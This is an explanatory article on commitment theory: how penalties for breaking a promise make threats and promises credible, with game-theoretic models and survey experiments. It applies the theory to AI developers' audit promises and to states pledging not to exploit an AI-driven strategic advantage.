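# Tying hands: how penalties for breaking a promise make AI commitments credible

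## What it means to tie one's hands

To tie one's hands is to make a promise or threat believable by arranging to suffer a loss later if one breaks it, but not if one keeps it. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the modern idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who developed it in the 1950s to address the Cold War problem of how the United States could credibly threaten a nuclear war that would also destroy the United States. Schelling's answer was to make retreat impossible, or so damaging that nobody would choose it. Political scientists have since used the idea to explain alliances, fixed exchange rates, balanced-budget laws and peace deals. In the 2020s, writers on AI policy applied it to the promises that AI companies and governments make.

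Suppose an AI developer announces that it will release no new model until an outside auditor has examined it. Customers, regulators and competitors would all like to know whether to believe this. But a careless developer that plans to skip the audit if a rival launches first can make the same announcement just as easily, so the announcement alone gives no reason to believe either developer.

In signalling theory, the developer is the sender, and whoever must decide whether to believe it is the receiver. The sender's type is what it privately is or wants, which here means how strongly an early launch would tempt it to break the promise. Only the sender knows its type, so it has private information. A statement that any type can make without losing anything is cheap talk. If careful and careless developers all make the same promise, and none would gain by doing otherwise, the result is a pooling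 equilibrium, and the promise doesn't help the receiver tell which developers are careful. In a separating equilibrium, the types send different signals, so the receiver can tell them apart.

Cheap talk works between parties who want the same thing. Barker, Power and colleagues (2019), in *Content, cost and context*, a survey of signalling in animals and people, note that a sender whose interests align with the receiver's has no reason to deceive, so the signal need not be costly. The audit promise is different because the developer wants the customer's trust even if it doesn't deserve that trust.

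### Costly signals

The standard remedy is a signal that a dishonest sender would lose too much by copying. The honest sender need not lose anything, because, as Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, a signal's credibility comes from the net loss it would impose on a hypothetical sender who is lying.

Economists found two ways to produce such a cost. The better known comes from Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, in which employers can learn something about a candidate from a degree because weaker candidates find it harder to earn, even if schooling is assumed to add nothing to productivity. In 1976 Spence contrasted this with a second mechanism, in a passage quoted in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020). The degree is an "exogenously costly" signal, whose cost varies with the quality of the seller (here, the candidate) and does not depend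 on how the buyer (the employer) responds. The alternative is a "contingent contract", which relies on the buyer's ability to observe the quality later and to deal with the seller on that basis. A product guarantee, for example, costs the maker of a good machine very little and the maker of a bad one a great deal, and the maker pays only after the machine has had time to break.

James Fearon, a political scientist, applied the pair to relations between states. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) called them sinking costs and tying hands, and built a model of each in which leaders never bluff. A sunk-cost signal is expensive to send but does not change the relative value of fighting and giving way. A tied-hands signal makes backing down worse for the sender if a rival challenges, and does the sender no harm if no challenge comes. The harm usually comes from what Fearon called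 audience costs, the losses that voters impose on a leader who backs down. For a company, the audience could be customers, staff, investors or other observers.

The supplement to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* outlines Fearon's game, which shows the difference algebraically. A defender values some territory at *v*. If a rival challenges and the defender fights, it wins with probability *p* and loses *c* by going to war, so fighting is worth *pv* − *c*. Backing down is worth zero. The defender can also send a signal of size *m*.

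- If it sank the cost, fighting is worth *pv* − *c* − *m* and backing down is worth −*m*. The two *m*'s cancel, and the defender does whatever it would have done anyway.
- If it tied its hands, fighting is still worth *pv* − *c*, but backing down is now worth −*m*. A defender that would have given way will fight once *m* exceeds *c* − *pv*.

A sunk cost can only convey information about the sender's intentions, while a penalty for backing down can also change what the sender does. The screening effect of a penalty is that only senders who mean to keep a promise are willing to make it. The binding effect is that the penalty makes breaking the promise unattractive, even to a sender who would otherwise want to. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might promise not to use advanced AI to threaten other states' survival, draws much the same distinction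 between conveying information about one's intentions and reshaping one's own choices.

If the penalty for skipping the audit is large enough, even a careless developer can promise one and will keep the promise. Developers of every type then make the same promise, so a customer can believe it but can't use it to tell careful developers from careless ones. That is enough for a customer who cares only about the audit, but not for one who wants to know how the developer behaves where it has promised nothing.

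Binding also matters because a sender's type can change. Boards replace chief executives, and the same chief executive may want different things once the company is ahead. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. A signal that would be credible if the sender's type were fixed can fail once the receiver expects that type to change. The receiver learns about current management from screening, but a penalty that survives a change of management also constrains the next one, though it is doubtful how often penalties do survive. In a passage Yoder quotes, Fearon thought that long-term commitments do not attach to a leader as firmly as those made in a crisis.

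### Four kinds of cost

For two decades, most writers on international signalling worked with Fearon's two mechanisms. Quek, who also tested the alternatives in experiments, noticed that the two differ in both timing and contingency. The sender incurs an ex ante cost when it sends the signal and an ex post cost afterwards. The size of a contingent cost depends on whether the sender does what it promised or threatened, while the sender incurs a non-contingent cost regardless. These two properties give four combinations, and Fearon had named only two of them.

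| | Non-contingent | Contingent |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | Sunk costs: a state builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory | Reducible costs: a state builds bomb shelters, which will cut its losses if it fights as threatened |
| Ex post | Installment costs: the state pays to maintain the base year after year | Tied-hands costs: a leader threatens war in public and loses support at home by backing down |

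The base appears twice because building it and running it are different costs of the same signal. Quek's cells are ideal types, and real signals usually mix them. Mobilising troops costs money at once, and a leader who does it publicly will also look foolish sending them home. Likewise, a developer that pays an auditor's retainer and then announces the audit has both sunk a fee and tied its hands, but only the announcement bears on whether the audit will happen.

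Reducible costs most resemble tied hands, since both depend on what the sender does later. Quek's shelters support a threat, because the state recovers part of what it spent on them by fighting. Patell and Guest reverse the mechanism for promises of restraint. The sender puts assets in escrow, gets them back if it honours the commitment and forfeits them if it does not. An AI developer could do the same with an audit. Unlike with tied hands, the developer has already handed over the money, so nobody has to be angry enough to extract it later. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied all four mechanisms to AI in 2023 and classed public commitments to test and evaluate models as tying hands.

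The table leaves out some related ideas. Removing an option altogether, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast, is best thought of as the limiting case in which the penalty has no upper bound. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) describes a state that commits in advance to a rule for how it will signal. This restricts what the state will communicate but leaves it free to fight or back down when challenged, so its hands are not tied in the sense used here.

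### Whose conduct sets off the penalty

The theory was developed for threats. Unlike a promise about one's own conduct, a threat carries a penalty that depends on the receiver's move as well as the sender's. In Fearon's game, the defender sends a signal, the rival sees it and decides whether to challenge, and the defender chooses between fighting and backing down only if challenged. If the rival does not challenge, the defender never incurs the tied-hands cost, even if it was bluffing.

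The developer breaks its audit promise by releasing the model without an audit, even if nobody challenges it, no customer believed the promise and no regulator relaxed because of it. The penalty for breaking the promise is receiver-independent, meaning that the sender's own conduct triggers it, whatever the receiver does in response to the signal. Patell and Guest change Fearon's definition in the same way. They attach the penalty to the aggression the sender promised to avoid, whereas Fearon attached it to retreat from a fight.

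The term "receiver-independent" does not appear in Quek's table, and the property does not follow from either of the table's dimensions, since Fearon's original tied-hands cost is ex post and contingent but not receiver-independent. Spence's phrase "independent of the buyer's response" can also mislead, because it is part of his definition of a signal that is costly in itself, like the degree. The contingent contract depends heavily on what the buyer later sees and does.

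A receiver-independent cost can still depend on other people. Barker and colleagues separate audience-independent costs, which the sender incurs without anyone else's involvement, from audience-dependent costs, which others impose. One of their examples is firewalking as a religious vow in Tamil Nadu. A devotee who falls on the coals gets burned whether or not anyone is watching, but people gossip about the fall only if there was a crowd to see it. Some audience-dependent costs fall only on deceivers who are exposed, as when a newspaper fires a reporter whose stories turn out to have no basis. The damage to a developer's reputation from skipping the audit is of this kind. The developer's conduct alone triggers it, but the developer loses nothing unless somebody notices and cares.

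Sometimes the receiver of the signal is also the one who punishes a broken promise. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, analysed sellers whose promises no court will enforce, so buyers can punish a breach only by no longer buying. The penalty then depends on how buyers respond to the signal, since a seller whom nobody trusted has no sales to lose. An AI developer's promise to its customers may work partly like this, and partly through penalties from staff, investors and regulators, who are not customers.

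Promises of restraint can also put an honest sender at a disadvantage. Yoder argues that an honest sender can often make a threat without losing anything, because it intends to follow through and will never face the penalty, whereas the main ways for a state to show peaceful intentions, such as cutting arms or depending economically on the other side, leave even a peaceful state more exposed. In the same way, the audit takes time that a competitor may use, even though an honest developer will never face the penalty. Some careful developers will hesitate to promise for that reason, and if they promise only something weaker, careless developers can more easily match it.

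### What a penalty needs

A later penalty can make a promise believable only if five conditions are met, and a weakness in any one can make the other four ineffective.

The penalty must have a clear trigger. Schelling advised a state making a threat "to leave as little room as possible for judgment or discretion" in carrying it out, and the same applies to promises. A promise about release should specify whether giving the model to a few hundred business customers counts, and a promise of an outside audit should specify whether the auditor can be someone the developer pays and can dismiss. Otherwise, the developer can do what the receiver feared and deny that it broke the promise.

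Someone must be able to observe the breach. Outsiders can see a public launch, but they may not be able to tell whether the auditor examined the launched model or an earlier version. The sender weighs the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that others notice the breach and punish it. If skipping the audit is worth $100 million and the penalty is $300 million, but the developer expects only a one in four chance of paying it, the expected penalty is $75 million and the developer skips the audit.

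A penalty needs someone to impose it, as well as observers to notice the breach. Barker and colleagues stress that punishing also hurts the punisher, so each observer would prefer that another did it. A customer who cancels a contract loses a useful model, and an employee who resigns loses a salary. The punisher must also object to the breach. Yoder doubts that hawkish voters will punish a leader for breaking a conciliatory promise to an adversary, and a developer's investors may be just as forgiving of an early launch that makes money. It is hard to check in advance whether anyone is willing to punish, because a penalty that works perfectly is never imposed. Barker and colleagues say the same of signals in general, since researchers can't observe the penalties for deceit where nearly everyone is honest.

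The penalty must outweigh what the sender most tempted to cheat would gain by cheating when the temptation is greatest. Patell and Guest set this standard for states and doubt that reputation alone can meet it. They worry that advanced AI could make the gain enormous while putting the AI's owner beyond the reach of those who would punish it, so that a penalty that looks ruinous when the sender makes the promise looks trivial when the sender breaks it. The same problem can arise on a commercial scale, even without their more dramatic scenarios. A fine that would bankrupt a start-up may be negligible for the same company three years later.

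Finally, the sender must have no easy way out of the commitment. The most obvious way out is an escape clause, a written condition under which the sender may set the commitment aside, for instance if a competitor releases a comparable model first. A sender may have good reasons for wanting one. Reiter argues that states contemplating war nearly always keep this kind of flexibility, because fighting the wrong war would be so damaging, and that much apparent hand-tying therefore doesn't bind them. The other side may also offer a way out. *Untying Hands* (Quek 2021) studies disputes in which one state ties its hands and its opponent tries to untie them. And a developer that wrote its own promise can usually rewrite it. If it can drop the audit requirement with a short notice on its website and release the model the next day, then the penalty for breaking the promise is only as large as the penalty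 for changing it.

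## Models of when a penalty makes a promise believable

How large a penalty has to be depends on how much the sender is tempted to cheat, what the receiver's trust is worth to the sender, what the sender would get by staying silent, and what the receiver would infer from silence. Game theorists model this by specifying who moves when and what each outcome is worth to each player. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

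### Fearon's game of threats

In Fearon's 1997 game, a rival uses a defender's signal to judge whether the defender would fight for a piece of territory. Only the defender knows *v*, the value it puts on the territory. It chooses a signal of size *m*, which can be zero, and the rival revises its guess about *v* before deciding whether to challenge. If the rival doesn't challenge, the defender keeps territory worth *v*. If the defender is challenged after tying its hands, it can expect *pv* − *c* from fighting, where *p* is its chance of winning and *c* is the cost of war, and −*m* from backing down. The rival gets the territory without a fight if the defender backs down, but most rivals would rather go without it than fight a war, so they want to challenge only a defender that will back down.

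Fearon found that leaders in this game never bluff, meaning they never send a signal of either kind and then fail to respond to a challenge. With tied hands, a defender that will certainly fight loses nothing by making the penalty for retreat larger, so it makes the penalty as large as it can. Yoder explains that a limited signal therefore conveys weakness, since a resolved defender would have sent a bigger one. A weak defender that wants to look resolved must match the biggest signal, and at that size backing down may be worse for it than fighting. It can therefore either send no signal or commit itself to fighting.

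Fearon's other main result is that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands creates a greater risk of war. Both effects arise because the penalty for tied hands applies only if the defender backs down. A defender that sinks costs loses them even if the signal works, whereas one that ties its hands loses nothing if the signal scares off the rival. But some rivals will challenge anyway, because they want the territory badly or have misjudged the defender. A defender that has only sunk costs can then still give way, while one with tied hands fights a war it would have preferred to avoid. Similarly, a penalty can lead a sender to keep a promise after it has become a bad idea, for instance by holding back a new model for an audit when releasing it would fix a serious security flaw in the old one.

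Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), illustrate the two mechanisms with a numerical example in which the challenger sends the signal. The challenger gets 10 if its opponent backs down, −10 if it backs down itself, and 0 if it never starts the crisis. War is worth −12 to a weak challenger and −1 to a tough one, so a weak challenger that meets resistance will back down.

Suppose first that escalating lowers a tough challenger's payoff by 5 and a weak one's by 11, whatever happens next. Even if the opponent gives way at once, the weak challenger gets 10 − 11 = −1, which is worse than doing nothing. Only tough challengers therefore escalate, and the opponent can safely believe them. But escalating would not make a weak challenger any more willing to fight.

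Now suppose the challenger instead promises its public that it will not back down, and that breaking this promise would lower its payoff by 6. Giving way is now worth −16, so even the weak challenger prefers war at −12. The opponent can expect either type to fight. It would lose 12 or 15 in a war but only 10 by giving way, so it gives way. Both types of challenger get what they want. The opponent never learns which type it faced, but giving way was its better choice against either.

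Slantchev also tries a sunk cost of 7 instead of 11, which is too small to keep weak challengers out. Some of them bluff unless tough challengers are very common. The signal still helps, because the opponent resists only 15% of the time instead of half the time, and war becomes about a third as likely. Weak challengers bluff here but not in Fearon's game, probably because the cost of escalating is fixed. If a tough challenger could choose how much to spend, it would spend enough that weak ones would not imitate it.

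Real signals usually combine sunk costs with tied hands. Slantchev (2005) argued in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilising troops does both. The state must pay for the troops whatever happens, but they also make it more likely to win, which raises *p* and therefore *pv* − *c* in the notation above. This widens the gap between fighting and backing down by making fighting more attractive, without anyone punishing a retreat.

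In Slantchev's model, the state that holds the territory first chooses how many troops to raise. The state that wants it, which alone knows how much it values the territory, then raises its own troops or drops its claim. The holder can then give way, attack or wait. If it waits, the claimant either attacks or gives up. When the chance of winning depends on how many troops each side has mobilised, bluffing becomes possible in equilibrium, and keeping the peace can take larger armies than fighting a war. Slantchev adds that if states can commit themselves by purely military means, there is less reason to think that democracies, whose voters are easily angered, are better at signalling.

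An AI developer can do something similar. If it builds a testing laboratory and hires the staff before it promises an audit, it cannot recover that money whether or not it goes through with the audit, but the audit will delay its launch by less. It then gains less by skipping the audit, so a smaller penalty is enough to make its promise believable.

### The audit promise in numbers

Suppose that promising an outside audit earns a developer trust worth 4, perhaps through contracts it would not otherwise have won. Skipping the audit is worth 10 to a careless developer but only 2 to a careful one, which wants to know what an auditor would find. A developer that promises nothing skips the audit and gets only the value of skipping it. One that promises the audit and has it done gets only the value of the trust. One that promises the audit and then skips it gets both, minus the expected penalty.

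| Trust | Expected penalty | Developer | Stay silent and skip | Promise and audit | Promise and skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | Careful | 2 | **4** | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | Careless | **10** | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | Careful | 2 | **4** | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | Careless | 10 | 4 | **11** |
| 12 | 13 | Careful | 2 | **12** | 1 |
| 12 | 13 | Careless | 10 | **12** | 9 |

In the first pair of rows, the penalty is 10 and the developer has a 50% chance of suffering it, so the expected penalty is 5. The careful developer promises and keeps its word. The careless one would get 9 by lying and 10 by staying silent, so it stays silent. Customers can then tell the two apart, which is the screening effect. The expected penalty is only half of what the careless developer gains by skipping the audit, so it would not make that developer keep a promise, but it is enough to make lying slightly worse for it than staying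 silent.

If the chance of punishment drops to 30%, the expected penalty is 3. Lying is now worth 11 to the careless developer, so it promises and cheats. The careful developer makes the same promise and keeps it, but customers can't tell the two developers apart.

If trust is worth 12 and the expected penalty is 13, both developers promise an audit and go through with it. The penalty is large enough to make them keep the promise, but because both make it, the promise no longer distinguishes one developer from the other.

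A developer makes a false promise only if lying pays more than both staying silent and keeping the promise. Lying is better than silence if the trust is worth more than the expected penalty, and better than keeping the promise if the gain from skipping the audit is larger than the expected penalty. To prevent a false promise, the expected penalty therefore has to exceed the smaller of these two benefits.

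A promise becomes harder to police as it becomes more valuable. A penalty of 5 separates careful developers from careless ones when trust is worth 4, but if trust is worth 12, the careless developer can make 17 by lying, compared with 10 by staying silent. Larger penalties alone also won't get careless developers to commit. While trust is worth only 4, the careless developer will stay silent however severe the penalty. It will commit only if the reward for promising exceeds the gain it gives up by keeping the promise, or if somebody can make it promise.

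All of this assumes that the gain from cheating stays the same. Suppose the careful developer promises an audit when the expected penalty for skipping it is 5 and the gain is 2. A year later, a competitor is about to launch, and the gain rises to 8. The developer has already benefited from customers' trust, so it compares 8 with 5 and breaks its promise. It was honest when it made the promise, and customers correctly took the promise as evidence that it was careful, but they were wrong to expect the audit. The same may have happened in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

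### When receivers expect some cheating

The table also holds the value of trust fixed for simplicity, but customers who expect some developers to cheat would pay less for a promise. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and customers value a promise in proportion to the chance that the audit will happen. A promise certain to be kept is still worth 4, and the expected penalty is 3.

If every careless developer lied, only half of the promises would be good and each would be worth 2. Lying would then earn a careless developer 2 + 10 − 3 = 9, less than it gets by staying silent. But if no careless developer lied, a promise would be worth 4 and a careless developer would gain by lying. In equilibrium, only some careless developers lie, and a promise is worth exactly 3, so a careless developer does equally well by lying or staying silent. A promise is worth 3 when three in four promises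 are good, which means one in three careless developers lies.

On average, customers get what they pay for, since they pay for a promise that is 75% reliable. The careful developer bears the loss, because it gets 3 for a promise it will certainly keep. If the expected penalty fell to 1, even the careful developer would skip an audit it had promised, so customers would pay nothing for the promise and no developer would bother to make it.

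Customers can also check what they are buying and leave. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who deal with the same AI developer many times and can pay to monitor whether its product is safe. The paper defines trust as monitoring less often. Developers choose between safe AI, which costs more to make, and unsafe AI, which exposes them to a penalty from regulators. Both sides gradually switch to whatever strategies earn more.

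If users adopt the product without checking, the developer chooses safety only if the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety. A much smaller penalty can be enough if users check and leave after one bad experience. For example, over ten rounds with revenue of 10 a round, an extra safety cost of 4 and a penalty of 2, a safe developer earns 6 a round. An unsafe one earns 8 a round from users who never check, but an average of 0.8 a round from users who leave after the first.

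Checking costs money, so when every developer is safe, a user who never checks does better than one who always checks. Users then check less, and unsafe development becomes profitable again. Bashir and colleagues found that safe and widely adopted AI emerges when penalties exceed the extra cost of safety and users can still afford to check at least occasionally. For the audit promise, this means that the 50% chance of punishment may fall because customers believe the promise.

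### A promise not to exploit an AI advantage

In the audit example, a careless developer can stay silent and do well. Patell and Guest model a case in which silence is disastrous. State A expects AI to give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to get its way against all rivals and to go on doing so indefinitely. State B fears for its survival and could start a preventive war before A gets there. A would like to promise that it will not exploit the advantage. It moves first:

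1. A learns whether it is restrained or aggressive, while B knows only the odds. A then ties its hands with a signal of size *m*.
2. B sees the signal and decides whether to go to war. A war ends the game.
3. If B has held off, A gains the advantage and either exploits it or does not.

| Outcome | Restrained A | Aggressive A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B goes to war | −*c* | −*c* | −*c* |
| A holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
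| A exploits its advantage | −*m* | *V_D* − *m* | −*V_B* |

*V_D* is the value of domination to an aggressive A, and *V_B* is B's loss if A dominates it. *V_B* is larger than *c*, so B would choose war if it were sure A would exploit its advantage.

There is a pooling equilibrium in which both types of A send the same signal, B does not attack, and neither type exploits its advantage. At the last move, a restrained A gains nothing by exploiting. An aggressive A would get *V_D* − *m* from exploiting and zero from holding back, so it holds back if *V_D* ≤ *m*. B expects restraint from both types and so has no reason to attack. Both types send the signal because B would treat its absence as a sign of aggression and attack. The equilibrium therefore exists exactly when the penalty *m* is at least as large as *V_D*, an aggressive state's full gain from domination. The penalty has a binding effect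 here but no screening effect, because both types send the same signal.

Patell and Guest prove that a restrained A cannot set itself apart by sending a signal that an aggressive A would not send. Suppose there were such a separating equilibrium. B would trust whoever sent the signal and attack whoever did not, so an aggressive A would end up in a war and get −*c*. If it sent the signal instead, B would hold off, and A could wait for its advantage, then exploit if *V_D* exceeded *m* and hold back if not. That is worth at least zero, which is better than −*c*, so the aggressive A would send the signal too, contradicting the assumption that only a restrained A sends it.

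The proof does not depend on the size of the penalty. An aggressive A can always promise and then keep the promise, and it prefers even that to war. The careless developer, by contrast, stayed silent because silence was worth 10 to it. This suggests that if regulators or large customers refuse to deal with developers that make no safety promises, developers of every type will make them, and the promises will stop distinguishing between developers. The promises may still bind if the penalties are large enough.

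Patell and Guest then alter the game so that separation becomes possible. If A holds back, B might eventually build powerful AI of its own. Suppose that an aggressive A dreads this and loses *r* by leaving its advantage unused, while a restrained A does not mind. An aggressive A stays silent, and accepts war, only if war is no worse than either of its alternatives:

- Promising and then exploiting must be worth no more than war, so *V_D* − *m* ≤ −*c*, or *V_D* ≤ *m* − *c*.
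- Promising and then holding back must also be worth no more than war, so −*r* ≤ −*c*, or *c* ≤ *r*.

If domination is worth 10 and war brings a loss of 4, the penalty must be at least 14, compared with 10 for the pooling equilibrium of the basic game. An aggressive A must also lose at least 4 by living with its own restraint, which means it would rather fight now than hold a decisive advantage and never use it. Such a state would be strange, though perhaps not impossible. B might not welcome the extra information either, because it learns that A is aggressive from A's silence and a war follows, whereas pooling avoids war.

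Sunk costs fail even in the altered game. An aggressive A would gain 10 by domination and lose 4 in a war, so it would be deterred only if it had to give up more than 14 to send the signal. A restrained A would not dominate, and it would not give up 14 to avoid losing 4 in a war. Raising the sacrifice enough to deter the aggressive type would therefore deter the restrained type first. Promises differ from threats here because the honest sender in Fearon's game has more to gain than the dishonest one.

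Patell and Guest leave open the possibility of restraint. The basic game assumes that B is certain A will gain a decisive advantage, but they doubt that such an advantage is even technically possible. Suppose that B would lose 10 in a war and 100 under domination. If B is sure that the advantage is coming, it will fight unless it thinks the chance of exploitation is 10% or less. If B thinks there is only a one in four chance that A will gain the advantage, it can accept a 40% chance that A would then exploit it, so a much less credible promise is enough to prevent war. B may also expect to catch up later, in which case the promise needs to hold only until then.

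### Power shifts and type shifts

The condition *V_D* ≤ *m* compares a penalty A arranges now with a temptation it will face later. Patell and Guest describe two ways this comparison can go wrong.

The power shift problem is that the temptation to break a promise grows, or the penalty shrinks, as the sender becomes stronger. States usually hold one another to their promises because they expect to deal with one another again, but future dealings would matter little to a state that dominated the rest. Money in escrow has the same weakness, because AI could multiply the size of the economy and make the deposit small by comparison. Patell and Guest don't think the penalty would vanish. A state that broke its word would have to rule as a tyrant when it could have been admired for its prosperity, and it might mind that, though probably not enough to keep its promise.

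Yoder points out that growing power makes a state's threats more believable, but its promises less so. A rising state that threatens to fight today will be even more willing to fight later, so its rivals have good reason to take the threat seriously. Its good behaviour is less informative, because a hostile state also has reason to behave well until it is strong, since revealing its aims earlier would provoke opposition while others can still stop it. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, which had done little to challenge the American-led order. American observers learned little from this because they knew that a hostile China would have behaved in the same way. Similarly, a developer that keeps its safety promises while it is behind may also keep them in the lead, but its record so far is weak evidence that it will.

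Patell and Guest model the type shift problem, in which the sender itself changes, by supposing that a restrained A has a probability *q* of turning aggressive before it gains its advantage. B then expects to lose *qV_B* if it holds off and *c* if it fights, so it holds off only if *q* ≤ *c*/*V_B*. With the numbers above, B will attack if it sees more than a 10% chance that A's next government will be aggressive, even if it is certain that the present one is not.

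This calculation assumes that A will exploit its advantage if it turns aggressive. In the basic game, it won't if *V_D* ≤ *m*, because the penalty then restrains aggressive states too, and B need not care whether A becomes one. A type shift is dangerous if the penalty was large enough to screen but not to bind, like the expected penalty of 5 in the audit example, or if the new leaders want domination more than the aggressive leaders the penalty was calculated for. A sender that expects to change should therefore rely on binding, with a penalty larger than what even its most strongly tempted future leaders would gain by breaking the promise. A power shift raises that gain, so a penalty that allows for new leaders may still be too small.

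Outsiders may be unable to tell the two problems apart, because the careful developer breaks its promise either way. Its gain from skipping the audit might have risen from 2 to 8 because a competitor was about to launch, or because the board had hired a chief executive who cared less about audits.

### When the penalty itself is private

In every model so far, both sides know how large the penalty is and how likely it is to be imposed. In practice, a developer probably knows better than its customers whether its investors would desert it over a broken promise. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, studied senders who privately know how strongly they can bind themselves. Each sender, however strongly bound, gets only what the most weakly bound sender would get if everyone knew how weak it was.

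In Li's main example, a borrower offers an investor an interest rate, and the investor decides how much to lend. The borrower then either repays with interest or defaults, in which case a court gives the borrower's assets to the investor. A borrower with many assets has a lot to lose by defaulting, but only the borrower knows how much it owns. If the investor knew too, a borrower with assets of at least 0.75 could offer 50% interest, borrow 0.5 and gain 0.25. A borrower with assets of only 0.1 could credibly offer no more than about 9% and would gain about 0.08.

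When assets are private, one might expect the two to meet halfway. Suppose that four borrowers in five are strong and that all of them offer 50%. The investor allows for some defaults and lends 0.2. Strong borrowers repay and gain 0.1, while weak ones default and gain 0.3. Li shows that this arrangement unravels:

- A strong borrower could offer slightly less than 20% instead. If the investor were sure of repayment, it would still lend almost 0.2, and the borrower would gain about 0.16 instead of 0.1.
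- A weak borrower would gain nothing by making that offer. It never pays the interest, so it cares only about the size of the loan, and the loan would be slightly smaller.
- The investor should therefore conclude that only a strong borrower would make the offer, and accept it. Strong borrowers then abandon the 50% rate.

The strong borrowers cannot settle at the lower rate either. Once they have left, anyone still offering 50% is obviously weak, so weak borrowers would do better to copy the new offer, take the larger loan and default. The process stops only at the rate of about 9%, which even a weak borrower will repay. Everyone offers it and gains about 0.08, including strong borrowers, who could have gained 0.25 if they had been able to prove their strength. Both kinds of borrower and the investor would have been better off under the arrangement that unravelled.

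The second step depends on the Intuitive Criterion, a rule under which a receiver who sees an unexpected offer should rule out any type of sender that would lose by making it, whatever the receiver came to believe. Without that rule, many other equilibria survive, including the one at 50%. The game is also played only once. Li notes the opposite result in earlier models of continuing relationships, where private information about commitment does affect the terms. AI developers mostly deal with the same customers year after year. The result probably fits a single major promise better than an annual audit.

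The result does extend to penalties that compensate nobody, which resemble a loss of reputation more closely than a court's seizure of assets does. Li's example is a government agency that refuses to pay a supplier and incurs a statutory fine. The supplier gets none of the fine, so default destroys value instead of transferring it. Every agency still gets the same terms as the agency facing the smallest fine, at least in equilibria where the supplier does not choose at random. In another extension, the receiver can refuse to deal. If the weakest sender would prefer no deal to the terms it would get, nobody trades, even if stronger senders could have made a worthwhile deal had the receiver known who they were.

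Li concludes that only policies that improve the worst case help. If the result carries over to AI developers, a minimum penalty for all companies would make their promises more believable, but raising penalties on companies that already have a lot to lose would not make anyone's promises more believable. Credible outside information can also help if it rules out the weakest type. A rating agency that sorts senders into bands does this for every band above the lowest, but each sender then gets the terms that suit the weakest member of its band.

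### What the models take for granted

All of these models assume that a breach is unmistakable and that the sender cannot rewrite the promise. Fearon's defender, for example, can fight or back down but cannot revise its commitment. An escape clause would add another move to the game, and the receiver would have to judge whether the sender had invoked it honestly.

The models also assume that temptation depends only on the sender and its situation, and they include no second developer making promises. In a race, one developer's decision to skip its audit may make skipping worth 8 to the next, so a penalty large enough to keep each developer to its promise separately might fail to keep either to it when they compete.

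In most of these models, punishment is automatic. The modeller subtracts a number, *m*, from the sender's payoff, and no voter or investor has to decide whether punishing is worth the trouble. Bashir and colleagues relax this assumption the most, since their users decide whether checking is worthwhile and can stop using the product, but the regulator's penalty is still fixed in advance.

Most players in these models also work out what every type of sender would do and draw the right conclusion from a signal that is slightly too small. Real leaders and publics may not, and Fearon left open why the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not rule it out in every real crisis.

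## Experiments on public threats and promises

In the models, receivers understand the penalty and somebody imposes it. Political scientists have tested both assumptions on real people, mostly with short invented scenarios called vignettes. They randomly vary a detail, such as whether a president made a threat, and compare the answers of people who read different versions.

The penalty for backing down is harder to measure from historical records than in experiments. Leaders who expect a heavy penalty avoid making threats they might not carry out, so the heaviest penalties seldom show up in the records (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015, *Backing Out or Backing In?*). In a vignette, the researcher can have the leader back down.

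### Do observers believe the sender?

In December 2017, Quek recruited 1,707 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They all read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek ran four experiments, one for each kind of cost, and randomly assigned each person to one of them.

Participants rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The cost to X was 0, 2 or 10, and participants knew that 0 meant "costless" and 10 meant "extremely costly". In the tied-hands experiment, X would incur the cost only if it did not carry out its threat. In the sunk-cost experiment, X had already incurred the cost and could not recover it. In the installment experiment, X would incur the cost over time whatever happened. In the reducible-cost experiment, X had already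 incurred the cost and would recover all of it by carrying out the threat.

| Average rating | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A large tied-hands penalty made the threat only 0.46 points more believable than no penalty did. If the penalty had no effect, a difference at least that big would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time. Quek made twelve such comparisons across the four experiments, so one or two could look significant by chance. The evidence for a difference between the large and small penalties is stronger, with a corresponding probability of about 0.1%.

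The small penalty was rated slightly lower than no penalty, though the difference could easily be chance. Quek takes the result as support for Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal suggests the sender lacks the resolve for a bigger one. If the same is true of promises, a developer may gain nothing by offering to pay a token fine for skipping an audit.

Reducible costs were the exception, since even a cost of 2 raised the rating by almost a point. Quek suggests that people find it easy to believe that a sender wants its money back. But reducible costs improved ratings the most partly because their ratings started lowest, which complicates the case for escrow. When the cost is 0, all four experiments describe the same free threat, but the ratings in the table's first column run from 3.11 to 4.45. Because Quek assigned people at random, the wording probably explains most of that gap,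 which is almost three times the effect of the largest tied-hands penalty. With a cost of 2, people found the tied-hands threat slightly more believable than the reducible one, and with a cost of 10 the two were almost equal.

Participants also didn't know how much X would gain by backing down. They could only compare the penalty with the top of the scale, so the experiment can't show whether people weigh a penalty against the gain from backing down.

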